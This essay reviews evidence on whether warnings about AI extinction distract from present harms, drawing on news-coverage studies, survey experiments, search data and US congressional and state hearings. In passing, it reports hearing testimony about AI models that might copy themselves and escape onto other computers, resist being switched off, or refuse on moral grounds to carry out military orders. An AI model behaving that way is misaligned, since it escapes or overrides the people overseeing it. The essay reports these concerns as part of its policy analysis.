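In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, complained that people were using a "ghost story" to hijack attention from the problem regulation has to solve. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies how to audit AI systems, said the same month that the "sci-fi narrative" distracts from tractable problems people could start on now. In October Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, objected more specifically to the claim that hypothetical harms matter more than existing ones, because accepting it shifts money and legislators' attention.

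The journal *Nature* made a longer case in an editorial that June. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* summarises the editorial as arguing that doomsday talk drives countries to race one another, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the argument for regulating them. The editorial also argued that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists run the debate. Price quotes the editorial's comparison of the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand".

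Bristow and colleagues, who collected arguments of this kind, list other ways companies may gain. A company that talks about extinction makes its product sound powerful. It can call for rules on hypothetical systems while avoiding rules on "lesser" ones, and it spends less time answering questions about copyright and surveillance. Richards and colleagues add in *Noema* magazine that time and attention are limited, so warnings about AI could also draw them away from climate change, pandemics and nuclear war.

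Together, these arguments require only that a few people who allocate grants, hearing time or drafting staff accept that extinction comes first, and that companies find this ranking convenient. Nobody has to stop caring about bias or fraud. This is the most defensible form of the distraction claim, and also the hardest to test, because it concerns how a small number of decision-makers spend their time.

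Some legislators have accepted the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms. The UK House of Lords said in 2024 that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords did not rule out catastrophe, but their examples of near-term risks included cyber attacks, disinformation and child sexual exploitation material. Their warning is slight evidence against the argument, because legislators who fear distraction can guard against it.

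### The reply, premise by premise

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and six co-authors reduce the distraction argument to two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to aim their proposals at future AI. The second is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

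They accept that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but say the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and caused the fear. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies have long dominated policy debates while playing down risks, so executives owe their influence to their wealth and position, whatever they say about danger.

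They find little sign that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures in early 2024, the company took it offline and its chief executive called the results "unacceptable". OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which suggests that it wanted less discussion of any harm. Frightening politicians would also be a risky way to avoid regulation. Politicians have acted on present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. The 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

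Swoboda and his co-authors reject the second premise because attention to one risk can increase attention to another, but they concede that some distraction may occur. Removing bias and abuse from a model's training data, for example, addresses present harms but may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A laboratory or regulator with a fixed budget would have to choose between the two kinds of work.

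The reply is strongest on causes. ChatGPT explains the investment boom better than the warnings do, and the warnings aren't needed to explain why rich companies have influence. The reply is weaker on politicians because it relies on two or three examples. Newsom's decisions in 2024 count against distraction, but the redirection claim predicts them, so they don't show that the warnings had no effect. They are also out of date as evidence, since California passed SB 53 the following year. Risto Uuk, one of the reply's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, though that doesn't affect whether the reasoning is sound.

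Price answers the *Nature* editorial by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and he accuses the editors of dismissing leading scientists without having comparable expertise. He is defending attention to extinction risk, while the critics' complaint is that this attention comes at the expense of other concerns. Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, pointed out in 2023 that views on this trade-off depend on how likely people think extinction is. Those who think it almost impossible will regard any hearing on it as a waste, while those who put the chance above 10% will not, even if it displaces a hearing on bias. Studies of attention can measure what gets displaced, but not whether the exchange was worthwhile.

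### What news stories warn about

*Dream machine* (2026) repeats the common complaint that the press skips over practical concerns such as privacy and copyright in favor of existential threats. But the threats it calls existential include the death of art and catastrophic unemployment as well as human extinction. Researchers who have sorted news stories into narrower categories find that extinction makes up a small part of the coverage.

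The largest count of AI harms in news coverage comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). It covers English-language articles about AI that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the articles that described harms and to summarise each harm, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest into the same categories. One article can describe several harms, so the shares below overlap.

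Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6% of these articles. Legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, appeared in 32.9%, and existential risks, which included loss of control over AI and human extinction, appeared in 7.24%. Right-leaning news outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

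These figures are approximate. On the hand-sorted summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of true cases it found with the share of its finds that were correct, so the researchers reported only the six of twelve categories in which it found at least 70% of the true cases. Paywalls and dead links also kept them from reading about three-quarters of the articles on their list. The existential category also leaves out some catastrophic risks, such as instructions for building biological weapons, which were placed under content safety. Even so, it is hard to imagine that correcting these errors would make extinction the main subject of AI coverage.

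Estimates of extinction coverage can depend heavily on how a study categorizes articles. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a companion study by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), sorted 12,385 articles from six countries using a Massachusetts Institute of Technology scheme that has no separate category for extinction. Extinction stories fell under AI system safety, failures and limitations, which appeared in 20% of the American articles. Within that category, right-leaning outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind, while left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots whose safeguards break easily. The 20% therefore overstates extinction coverage, because it includes many stories about ordinary malfunctions.

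*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. A search found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Three Swedish-speaking academics divided these 74 among themselves for coding and recorded a risk only if it was part of the main argument. Short-term risk meant a concrete, present problem, and long-term risk meant a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence. Of the 74 pieces, 31 were about short-term risk, 11 were about long-term risk and 32 were about neither. Both kinds of risk became more common after ChatGPT's launch, but short-term risk rose more.

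Academics wrote most of the long-term pieces, including four by one mathematician. None came from computer scientists, politicians or campaigning organisations. The sample is small, and each piece seems to have had only one coder, so the exact split could easily have come out differently. One of the researchers had also co-written two of the pieces, which a colleague coded. One of these, from February 2023, had a headline that translates roughly as "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems", so the distraction claim was in Swedish newspapers a month before the pause letter.

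None of these totals can show whether extinction stories pushed out other stories, because that requires a comparison over time. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) come closest to one in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They analysed 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Coverage of AI rose tenfold. In samples of sentences about danger, the share that presented AI itself as the threat rose from about a third to about two-thirds, largely because of stories about fraud and abuse.

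If coverage grows tenfold, near-term harms get less coverage than before only if their share falls below a tenth of its old level, and nothing in these studies suggests so large a fall. But Ryazanov and colleagues' data end on 31 May 2023, the day after the company heads signed their statement, and most of the period they cover after ChatGPT's launch came before the pause letter. ChatGPT caused most of the growth, and the study can't show how much coverage near-term harms would have gained if nobody had warned of extinction.

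Alarm about AI in the news may also have little to do with any warning. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to extract the lesson implied by each of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and compared them with 4,000 articles on other subjects. North American stories were the most cautionary. Besides risk, they stressed exploitation, greed and bias, which sound more like present harms than extinction. But North American journalism was more negative in general. About 33% of its AI articles were negative, compared with about 41% of its articles on other subjects. Once Piper and Pearman allowed for this negativity, North America's lead over the other regions in cautionary stories fell from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0.

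All of these samples end by October 2024, so they include no coverage of the 2026 warnings. They also count a front-page story the same as a brief item on an inside page, so if extinction stories got better placement, their 7% share of articles would understate their share of readers' attention.

### Experiments on readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. They balanced each sample by gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

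In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic danger. A second group read five about present harms such as discrimination or misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that style would not affect the answers.

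Participants then rated several possible effects of AI. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each one. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question mixed up probability with seriousness, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each effect was in the next ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions. The table shows the estimated effect of reading the extinction headlines.

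| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
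| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. They adjusted their p-values upwards because, with that many tests, about three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance even if there were no real effects.

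Extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are also positive, but only one, a small rise in the first experiment, is clearly statistically significant, so the evidence that worry spills over to immediate harms is weak. The seventh estimate is a drop of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in how serious people thought immediate harms would be. That fits the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment, whose figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. Among Americans, these headlines probably cause at most a very small drop. The third experiment had no British participants, so it can't show whether the drop would recur in Britain.

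In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, regardless of what they had read. Yet they rated the impact of the two as about equal, although a catastrophe for humanity would seem far worse. Either the scale was too coarse or many participants did not take the scenario literally. The paper's title is stronger than its results support. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more carefully that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

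Later work has not repeated Hoes and Gilardi's test. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, where concern about extinction rose among the 89 people who answered both before and after. They had chosen to attend, and the survey did not ask about present harms. *Paper Summary* describes an earlier study of Americans and Dutch people, in which mass media items raised awareness of extinction risk but did not increase the proportion who favoured military involvement in AI development. Both studies support the unsurprising part of Hoes and Gilardi's result, that warnings make people more worried about the danger they describe.

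### From readers to institutions

A person filling in a survey can rate both extinction and bias eight out of ten, but a committee with one free afternoon has to choose a subject. Its members could choose extinction even if they were as worried about bias as before. Similarly, attention to climate change fell during the pandemic while worry about it did not. Hoes and Gilardi measured worry after a single reading of five headlines, whereas the strong form of the distraction claim is about the time and money of people who hear such warnings for months, often from the heads of AI companies.

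At the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. Grunewald accepts this as some evidence of crowding out, but thinks it weak, because an international meeting naturally concentrates on risks that cross borders. The organisers likewise said that existing international and domestic processes were better suited to bias and misinformation. Whether they were right depends on what those processes then did, which a survey of newspaper readers doesn't measure.

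Public opinion may follow political parties' views rather than shape them. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Sören Holmberg, who found that Swedish voters followed their parties' views on computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s. If that is also true of AI, officials could lose interest in present harms while the public stayed worried, or the reverse.

### Searches, followers and grants

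Grunewald looked for distraction in what people and funders did. He describes himself as closer to those who worry about extinction than to those who concentrate on present harms. His main data were Google searches from January 2022 to late 2023. He assumed that searches for a topic such as copyright depend on interest in extinction risk, on interest in AI generally and on other things he could not observe. Interest in extinction risk, in turn, depends partly on interest in AI generally. As a linear equation, the model is

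Y = a + bX + cG + e

where Y is search interest in the topic, X is interest in extinction risk from AI, G is interest in AI generally and e stands for everything else. Including G matters because the launch of GPT-4 raised searches for almost everything to do with AI, which would otherwise look like an effect of the warnings. The number of interest is b, the change in Y when X rises and G stays the same. Grunewald measured the changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each series normally varies.

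More interest in extinction went with fewer searches for copyright (b = −0.3, 95% interval −0.4 to −0.1) and more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League (b = 0.3, 95% interval 0.1 to 0.5). An effect of 0.3 is modest, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. He could not distinguish the effect from zero for most of the other topics, advocates and organisations.

These numbers measure effects only if the unobserved influences on X and Y are unrelated, and Grunewald does not believe they are. For example, a television debate between a critic and a believer would raise searches for both. Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI*, also published in 2023, would have led readers to look up the organisation she founded even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The copyright result is no firmer, because people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. As a check, Grunewald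 confirmed that interest in extinction was associated with more searches for well-known people who warn about it, such as Stuart Russell (+0.3) and Max Tegmark (+0.2). But the same result would have appeared even if the model could not separate cause from coincidence. The results are consistent with little or no distraction, and hard to reconcile with a large effect on searches.

He also found that prominent critics gained followers on Twitter at least as quickly during and after the spring of 2023 as before. Whittaker, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan all saw sudden jumps. Some people may have followed the three because they were arguing against extinction warnings, so the gains do not necessarily reflect more interest in bias or surveillance.

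Funding is closer to what Buolamwini was worried about. The Ford and MacArthur foundations gave major grants in 2023 to the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and the Distributed AI Research Institute, all of which work on present harms. On 1 November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work, without saying over what period. These commitments rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slow one, because foundations take months to decide on a grant, and Grunewald could not establish whether the two MacArthur grants came before or after the warnings.

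Grunewald's last comparison, with environmentalism, is inconclusive. Air pollution contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide, and climate change, a more distant danger, may have drawn attention away from it. Air pollution's share of deaths has still fallen in rich and middle-income countries, but it might have fallen faster if climate change had been less prominent as an issue.

### What moves people to act

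The best available test suggests that extinction doesn't grip people, which makes it less likely to be crowding other harms out of their minds. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

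In this test, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds put it fourth. Weapons of mass destruction, also a catastrophic risk, did moderately well and beat two present harms, inequality and mental health. Most of their support came from Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People seem to have preferred themes they could easily picture, including some disasters, as the theory of availability would predict.

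The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, carried out the work with the campaign agency Blue State. They believe the danger of extinction is real and wanted a better way to get the public to demand rules, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. But they wrote the messages themselves, with only three per theme. A single line about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health, which would otherwise have averaged zero, so a better line about extinction might have raised that theme's score. The method also forces people to choose, so one theme has to come last even if people find all six persuasive.

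Search data point the same way. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the May 2023 statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, and his parents sued OpenAI. One easily understood harm seems to have raised public interest in regulation more than two years of warnings did. This fits poorly with both the distraction claim and the redirection claim, which assumes that the warnings put AI on the agenda. However, the test and the search data both predate Jacob Coxon's widely read warning of September 2026.

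Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build demand for broader rules on AI. If others take that advice, some of the pressure on legislators over chatbots and children will come from people whose greatest fear is extinction and who chose the subject because it tested better.

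## What did legislators discuss when lab leaders testified?

In two 2023 hearings, the heads of leading AI companies described severe risks to US senators. The Senate published transcripts of both, so readers can compare their warnings with the questions senators asked next. Sam Altman of OpenAI testified on 16 May, two weeks before he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified on 25 July, eight weeks after he signed it. Both appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Its senior Republican was Josh Hawley of Missouri.

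### Altman asks for a licence

In his mild opening statement, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman praised the technology and suggested that the government might combine licensing and testing for models above some capability threshold. It was Blumenthal who brought up extinction. He quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of job losses, since these were Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare.

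Altman answered the question about jobs by saying that he expected GPT-4 to automate some of them away and to create better ones. He called it "a tool, not a creature". Another witness, Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and frequent critic of AI companies, pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told the senators what was. Altman then said that his industry could cause significant harm to the world and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong", but he did not mention extinction.

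Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of AI developers might kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any project above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. When Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked which capabilities should trigger a licence, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that the licence was meant for much more powerful future systems, and that existing models' capabilities did not require a licensing agency.

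Of the first twelve senators to question the witnesses, only Kennedy based a question on the possibility that AI could kill everyone. Hawley asked whether models that predict public opinion could help campaigns manipulate undecided voters. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota said that when she asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place, the tweet directed voters to an invented address. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked how OpenAI would pay musicians such as Garth Brooks. Alex Padilla of California asked about languages other than English, and Cory Booker of New Jersey asked about the small number of companies in control. Ossoff warned Altman to get "way ahead" of child safety. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, and Lindsey Graham, its senior Republican, returned several times to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

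More senators supported Altman's remedy, a federal agency to license AI, than shared his reasons for it. The law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Graham, Booker and Peter Welch of Vermont among the agency's supporters. Graham was the keenest, and he argued for licensing as a form of consumer protection. He said the three ways to protect people from any product were statutes, lawsuits and agencies. He described a mother who complains three times that an app's users are bullying her child, gets no answer, and cannot sue after the child's suicide. Then he compared AI companies with builders of nuclear power stations, who need a licence. Altman wanted to license systems that did not yet exist, whereas Graham wanted licences because social media companies had already escaped responsibility for harm.

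That difference would matter to anyone drafting the law. An agency designed around Graham's example would handle complaints and punish broken promises, while one designed around Altman's would need engineers able to tell whether a model could escape.

Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency. She asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and said existing regulators had made clear they could act in their own fields. Chris Coons of Delaware replied that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed. The redirection claim centres on this choice, and most senators who discussed it in May 2023 wanted a new agency.

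### Amodei describes a biological weapon

Amodei's warning was much more specific. At the July hearing, he said that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that nobody can get from Google or a textbook, which helps protect the public. According to him, the AI tools of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them.

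He asked Congress to require new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside experts and national security officials. He also wanted tighter security for the supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the models stored on companies' servers, and money for the science of testing, which he said was at an early stage. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, as long as they were in place by 2025 or 2026.

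The other two witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wanted licences and forced recalls of dangerous systems, so the whole panel was worried about catastrophe. Blumenthal, who was also worried, opened by talking about extinction, pandemic viruses and machines that resist being switched off. He said he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency that would also pay for research on countermeasures.

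Yet his first question was about threats to the 2024 election because, he said, nothing focuses the attention of Congress better than an election. The summary in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office, also begins with election security.

Blumenthal returned to catastrophic risk in his second round of questions. He asked about superhuman AI that could design a virus or poison Washington's water supply, "safety brakes" to shut down an out-of-control system, and the qualifications of people who test models for biological dangers. He also proposed requiring companies to report dangerous failures, and the witnesses nodded. California included a similar requirement in SB 53 two years later, though the transcript contains no evidence of a link.

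Three of his colleagues used their questions to ask about subjects other than biological weapons. Klobuchar asked about labels on faked political videos and about scammers who copy a granddaughter's voice to get money from her grandmother. Amodei replied that such fraud was already illegal, though he would support stronger protection. Blackburn asked about privacy and songwriters, and complained that a country playlist on Spotify had to be refreshed thirteen times before it offered the singer Martina McBride a song by a woman. Hawley questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, reported at $300 million and at least 10% of the company. He also asked about the Kenyan contractors who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT, for average pay of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour.

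Hawley did pick up Amodei's recommendation on the supply chain, and made it a question about China. He asked whether the United States should ban Chinese components and how an invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips. Amodei suggested looking at the problem from the other direction and asking whether American products were ending up in the wrong places. For several minutes, a warning about a danger to everyone became a discussion of a rival country. The redirection claim does not allow for this kind of shift, which became common in Congress two years later.

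### Who spoke, and what their accounts supported

These were the first two of six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The later ones covered legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of former industry insiders. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six, which included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach recorded who the witnesses worked for, then sorted passages of one to six lines into themes, looking for beliefs about AI that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up.

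Leach found three such beliefs. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman spoke of curing cancer, and Russell put the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. The second was that nobody can stop AI's development. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies are building technology that carries American values and must keep ahead of China. Leach argues that together these beliefs make light regulation of particular uses look sensible, and make a pause or a limit on companies' power look impossible or un-American. Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen".

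Leach thinks that the hearings neglected present harms such as discrimination and environmental damage, but attributes this mostly to the promise of future benefits and very little to fear of extinction. That fits poorly with the distraction claim as critics usually put it. A senator who believes that AI will cure cancer has a reason to tolerate biased software in the meantime, whether or not anyone has warned of extinction.

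Leach's claim that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" is stronger than the paper's evidence supports. Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the paper's own list has 21 witnesses. It places eight only in the technology industry and two more, Marcus and Bengio, in both academia and industry. More strikingly, nobody on the list came from a trade union or appeared as someone injured by an AI system.

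Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI down. But Altman asked for a licence that an agency could revoke, and Blumenthal listed licensing among the rules that had support from both parties. Licensing could stop a company from releasing a model. Leach quotes Altman's remark about protecting small companies as free-market rhetoric, though Altman made it while explaining which larger systems should need a licence. The hearings did contain a good deal of industry optimism, as Leach says. But Leach doesn't count how often each theme came up, so the study can't show how much time any of them took from other subjects.

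### From warnings to China, and then to parents

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing on winning the AI race, held by the Commerce Committee under the Texas Republican Ted Cruz. He asked for a single light-touch federal framework instead of different rules in each state, and said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. Two years earlier he had recommended tests that a model must pass before release.

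The subject of a hearing depends partly on which committee calls it. The table covers the main congressional hearings held before calls for new testimony began in August 2026.

| Date | Hearing | Leading subject | What set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate Judiciary, with Altman | Elections, jobs, children, copyright | ChatGPT, Altman's warnings and regret over social media |
| July 2023 | Senate Judiciary, with Amodei | Catastrophic risk for the chair, elections and companies' power for others | Warnings, and the coming election |
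| May 2025 | Senate Commerce, with Altman | American leadership in AI | A rival country |
| June 2025 | House committee on the Chinese Communist Party | China's AI | A rival country |
| September 2025 | Senate Judiciary, on chatbots | Harm to children | Victims |
| March 2026 | "Less Hype, More Help" | Useful applications, to judge by the title | None of these |
| April 2026 | House Oversight roundtable | Many, including human destruction | A company's disclosure, among other things |

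Rivalry with China brought catastrophic risk back into the discussion in June 2025, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified to the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Members asked about loss of control of AI as well as about Chinese models. An AI system that nobody can control is easier to discuss when it might belong to an adversary. But responses to that rivalry, such as export controls and faster building at home, do not make American companies test their own models.

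On 16 September 2025 Hawley, now chair of the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime, held a hearing with parents, including the father of Adam Raine, the teenager whose suicide had driven up searches for "AI regulation" a few weeks before. The hearing had nothing to do with warnings from laboratories. The FTC had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots days earlier, and six weeks after the hearing Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to bar companies from offering AI companions to children.

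The harm was easy to grasp, with a grieving family, a named product and a court case, and Congress had a bill on it within weeks. A bill isn't a law, and the speed of this one may partly reflect the years both senators had already spent on children and social media. Still, it is hard to argue that extinction warnings redirected Hawley to this subject, because the parents would have sued and testified even if no executive had ever mentioned extinction.

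*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a roundtable on AI and American power that a House Oversight subcommittee held on 16 April 2026. Anthropic had recently announced that it would restrict its Mythos model to selected customers because of the model's hacking ability, and many members openly worried about it. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he did not think AI would kill everyone but that the government should seriously fund AI safety research.

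Legislators raised a wide range of issues besides Crane's. James Walkinshaw of Virginia worried that federal workers were putting sensitive data into chatbots. William Timmons of South Carolina asked whether the law should bar AI systems from using a person's likeness in pornography, and Yassamin Ansari of Arizona raised AI's use in the war with Iran and its energy consumption. John McGuire of Virginia had an unusual fear about control, that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill. Eric Burlison of Missouri asked what districts should do to attract AI companies.

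The roundtable is a fair example of spillover in attention, because participants discussed one company's alarming news without dropping half a dozen older concerns. It is not evidence that this attention led to action. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he did not trust Congress to put common-sense guardrails in place.

### What state legislators noticed

State legislatures are a better place than Congress to look for effects on law, because they have passed far more AI legislation. *Regulating AI* compares the 18 reports that state AI committees had published with a catalogue of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 research documents. The researchers used the catalogue to represent research on human–computer interaction (how people use and are affected by computers) and neighbouring fields. They counted a risk whenever a report mentioned it explicitly, however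 briefly, and found no mention of AI systems pursuing their own goals.

| Risk | State reports mentioning it | Research documents mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of transparency | 50% | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 44% | 40% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
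| Loss of human agency | 5% | 33% |

The state committees and the researchers agree closely on discrimination and fraud, but the committees mentioned what the study calls high-risk, low-likelihood scenarios significantly less often. Only three of the 18 reports brought up cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. (The study's table of results gives this as 16%, but the text gives 13%, which doesn't match any whole number of reports.) "Low-likelihood" is a poor name for a category that includes cyberattacks, which happen every day.

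Almost all of these committees, except Vermont's from 2018, were created in 2023 or later, after the warnings had made news. They could therefore have considered catastrophic risk, but mostly did not. The warnings may have turned the states towards consumer harms, but they may equally have had no influence. Asked why they existed, 15 of the committees mentioned responsible governance, 11 economic growth and 10 better government services. Across sectors of the economy, they discussed the benefits of AI in more depth than its risks.

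The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, since they chose the research documents because they list risks, whereas a state report might spend most of its pages on schools and hospitals. States also run the services where biased software causes harm, and they may think of weapons as a federal matter. Without reports from before the warnings, it's impossible to tell whether the warnings led committees to pay more or less attention to mass harm.

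*Regulating AI* cites work by Parinandi and colleagues, who found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. States that care about consumers may be more inclined both to set up committees and to pass these laws. But if the committees do lead to such laws, a warning about extinction that prompts a state to set up a committee could slowly and indirectly redirect lawmakers toward consumer protection.

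*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, a 2023 paper by political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, reports an experiment on what makes state legislators pay attention to AI. The Schiffs worked with an AI think tank to email 7,355 state legislators. Some emails contained a story about AI, some contained expert information and others contained neither. The emails also differed in whether they presented AI as a matter of ethics or of economic competition. The Schiffs then tracked who clicked on links, registered for a webinar and attended it.

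Emails that told stories engaged legislators as well as emails that gave expert information, which suggests that a parent's testimony can get a legislator's attention as effectively as a scientist's briefing. Legislators also engaged more in states whose legislatures had more staff and resources, and in states that had previously done less about AI. These results do not show that near-term harms engage legislators more than extinction does, because none of the emails tested an extinction warning, and clicking on a link is a much smaller step than voting for a bill.

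### Were these concerns there before the warnings?

Several senators came to the May 2023 hearing with legislation they already wanted to pass. Durbin began with four bills on the online abuse of children, which his committee had approved unanimously the week before. Klobuchar told Marcus that his answer about unreliable news websites would help her argue for a bill she and Kennedy had already written, to let news organisations bargain with Google and Facebook. Blackburn and Blumenthal were trying to pass their Kids Online Safety Act, and Blackburn used a question about AI music to argue for a national privacy law. Blumenthal, Durbin, Graham, Coons and Booker all said that Congress had mishandled social media. Much as Kingdon's theory would predict, several senators were attaching solutions they already had to a new problem, AI.

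Blumenthal had asked ChatGPT how he would open the hearing, and he played the result in a cloned version of his voice. The speech was about the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and inequality. When he asked ChatGPT why it had chosen those themes, its answer cited his record on consumer protection and civil rights. ChatGPT, trained on older text, could predict what he would say about AI because he had been saying it about other technologies for years.

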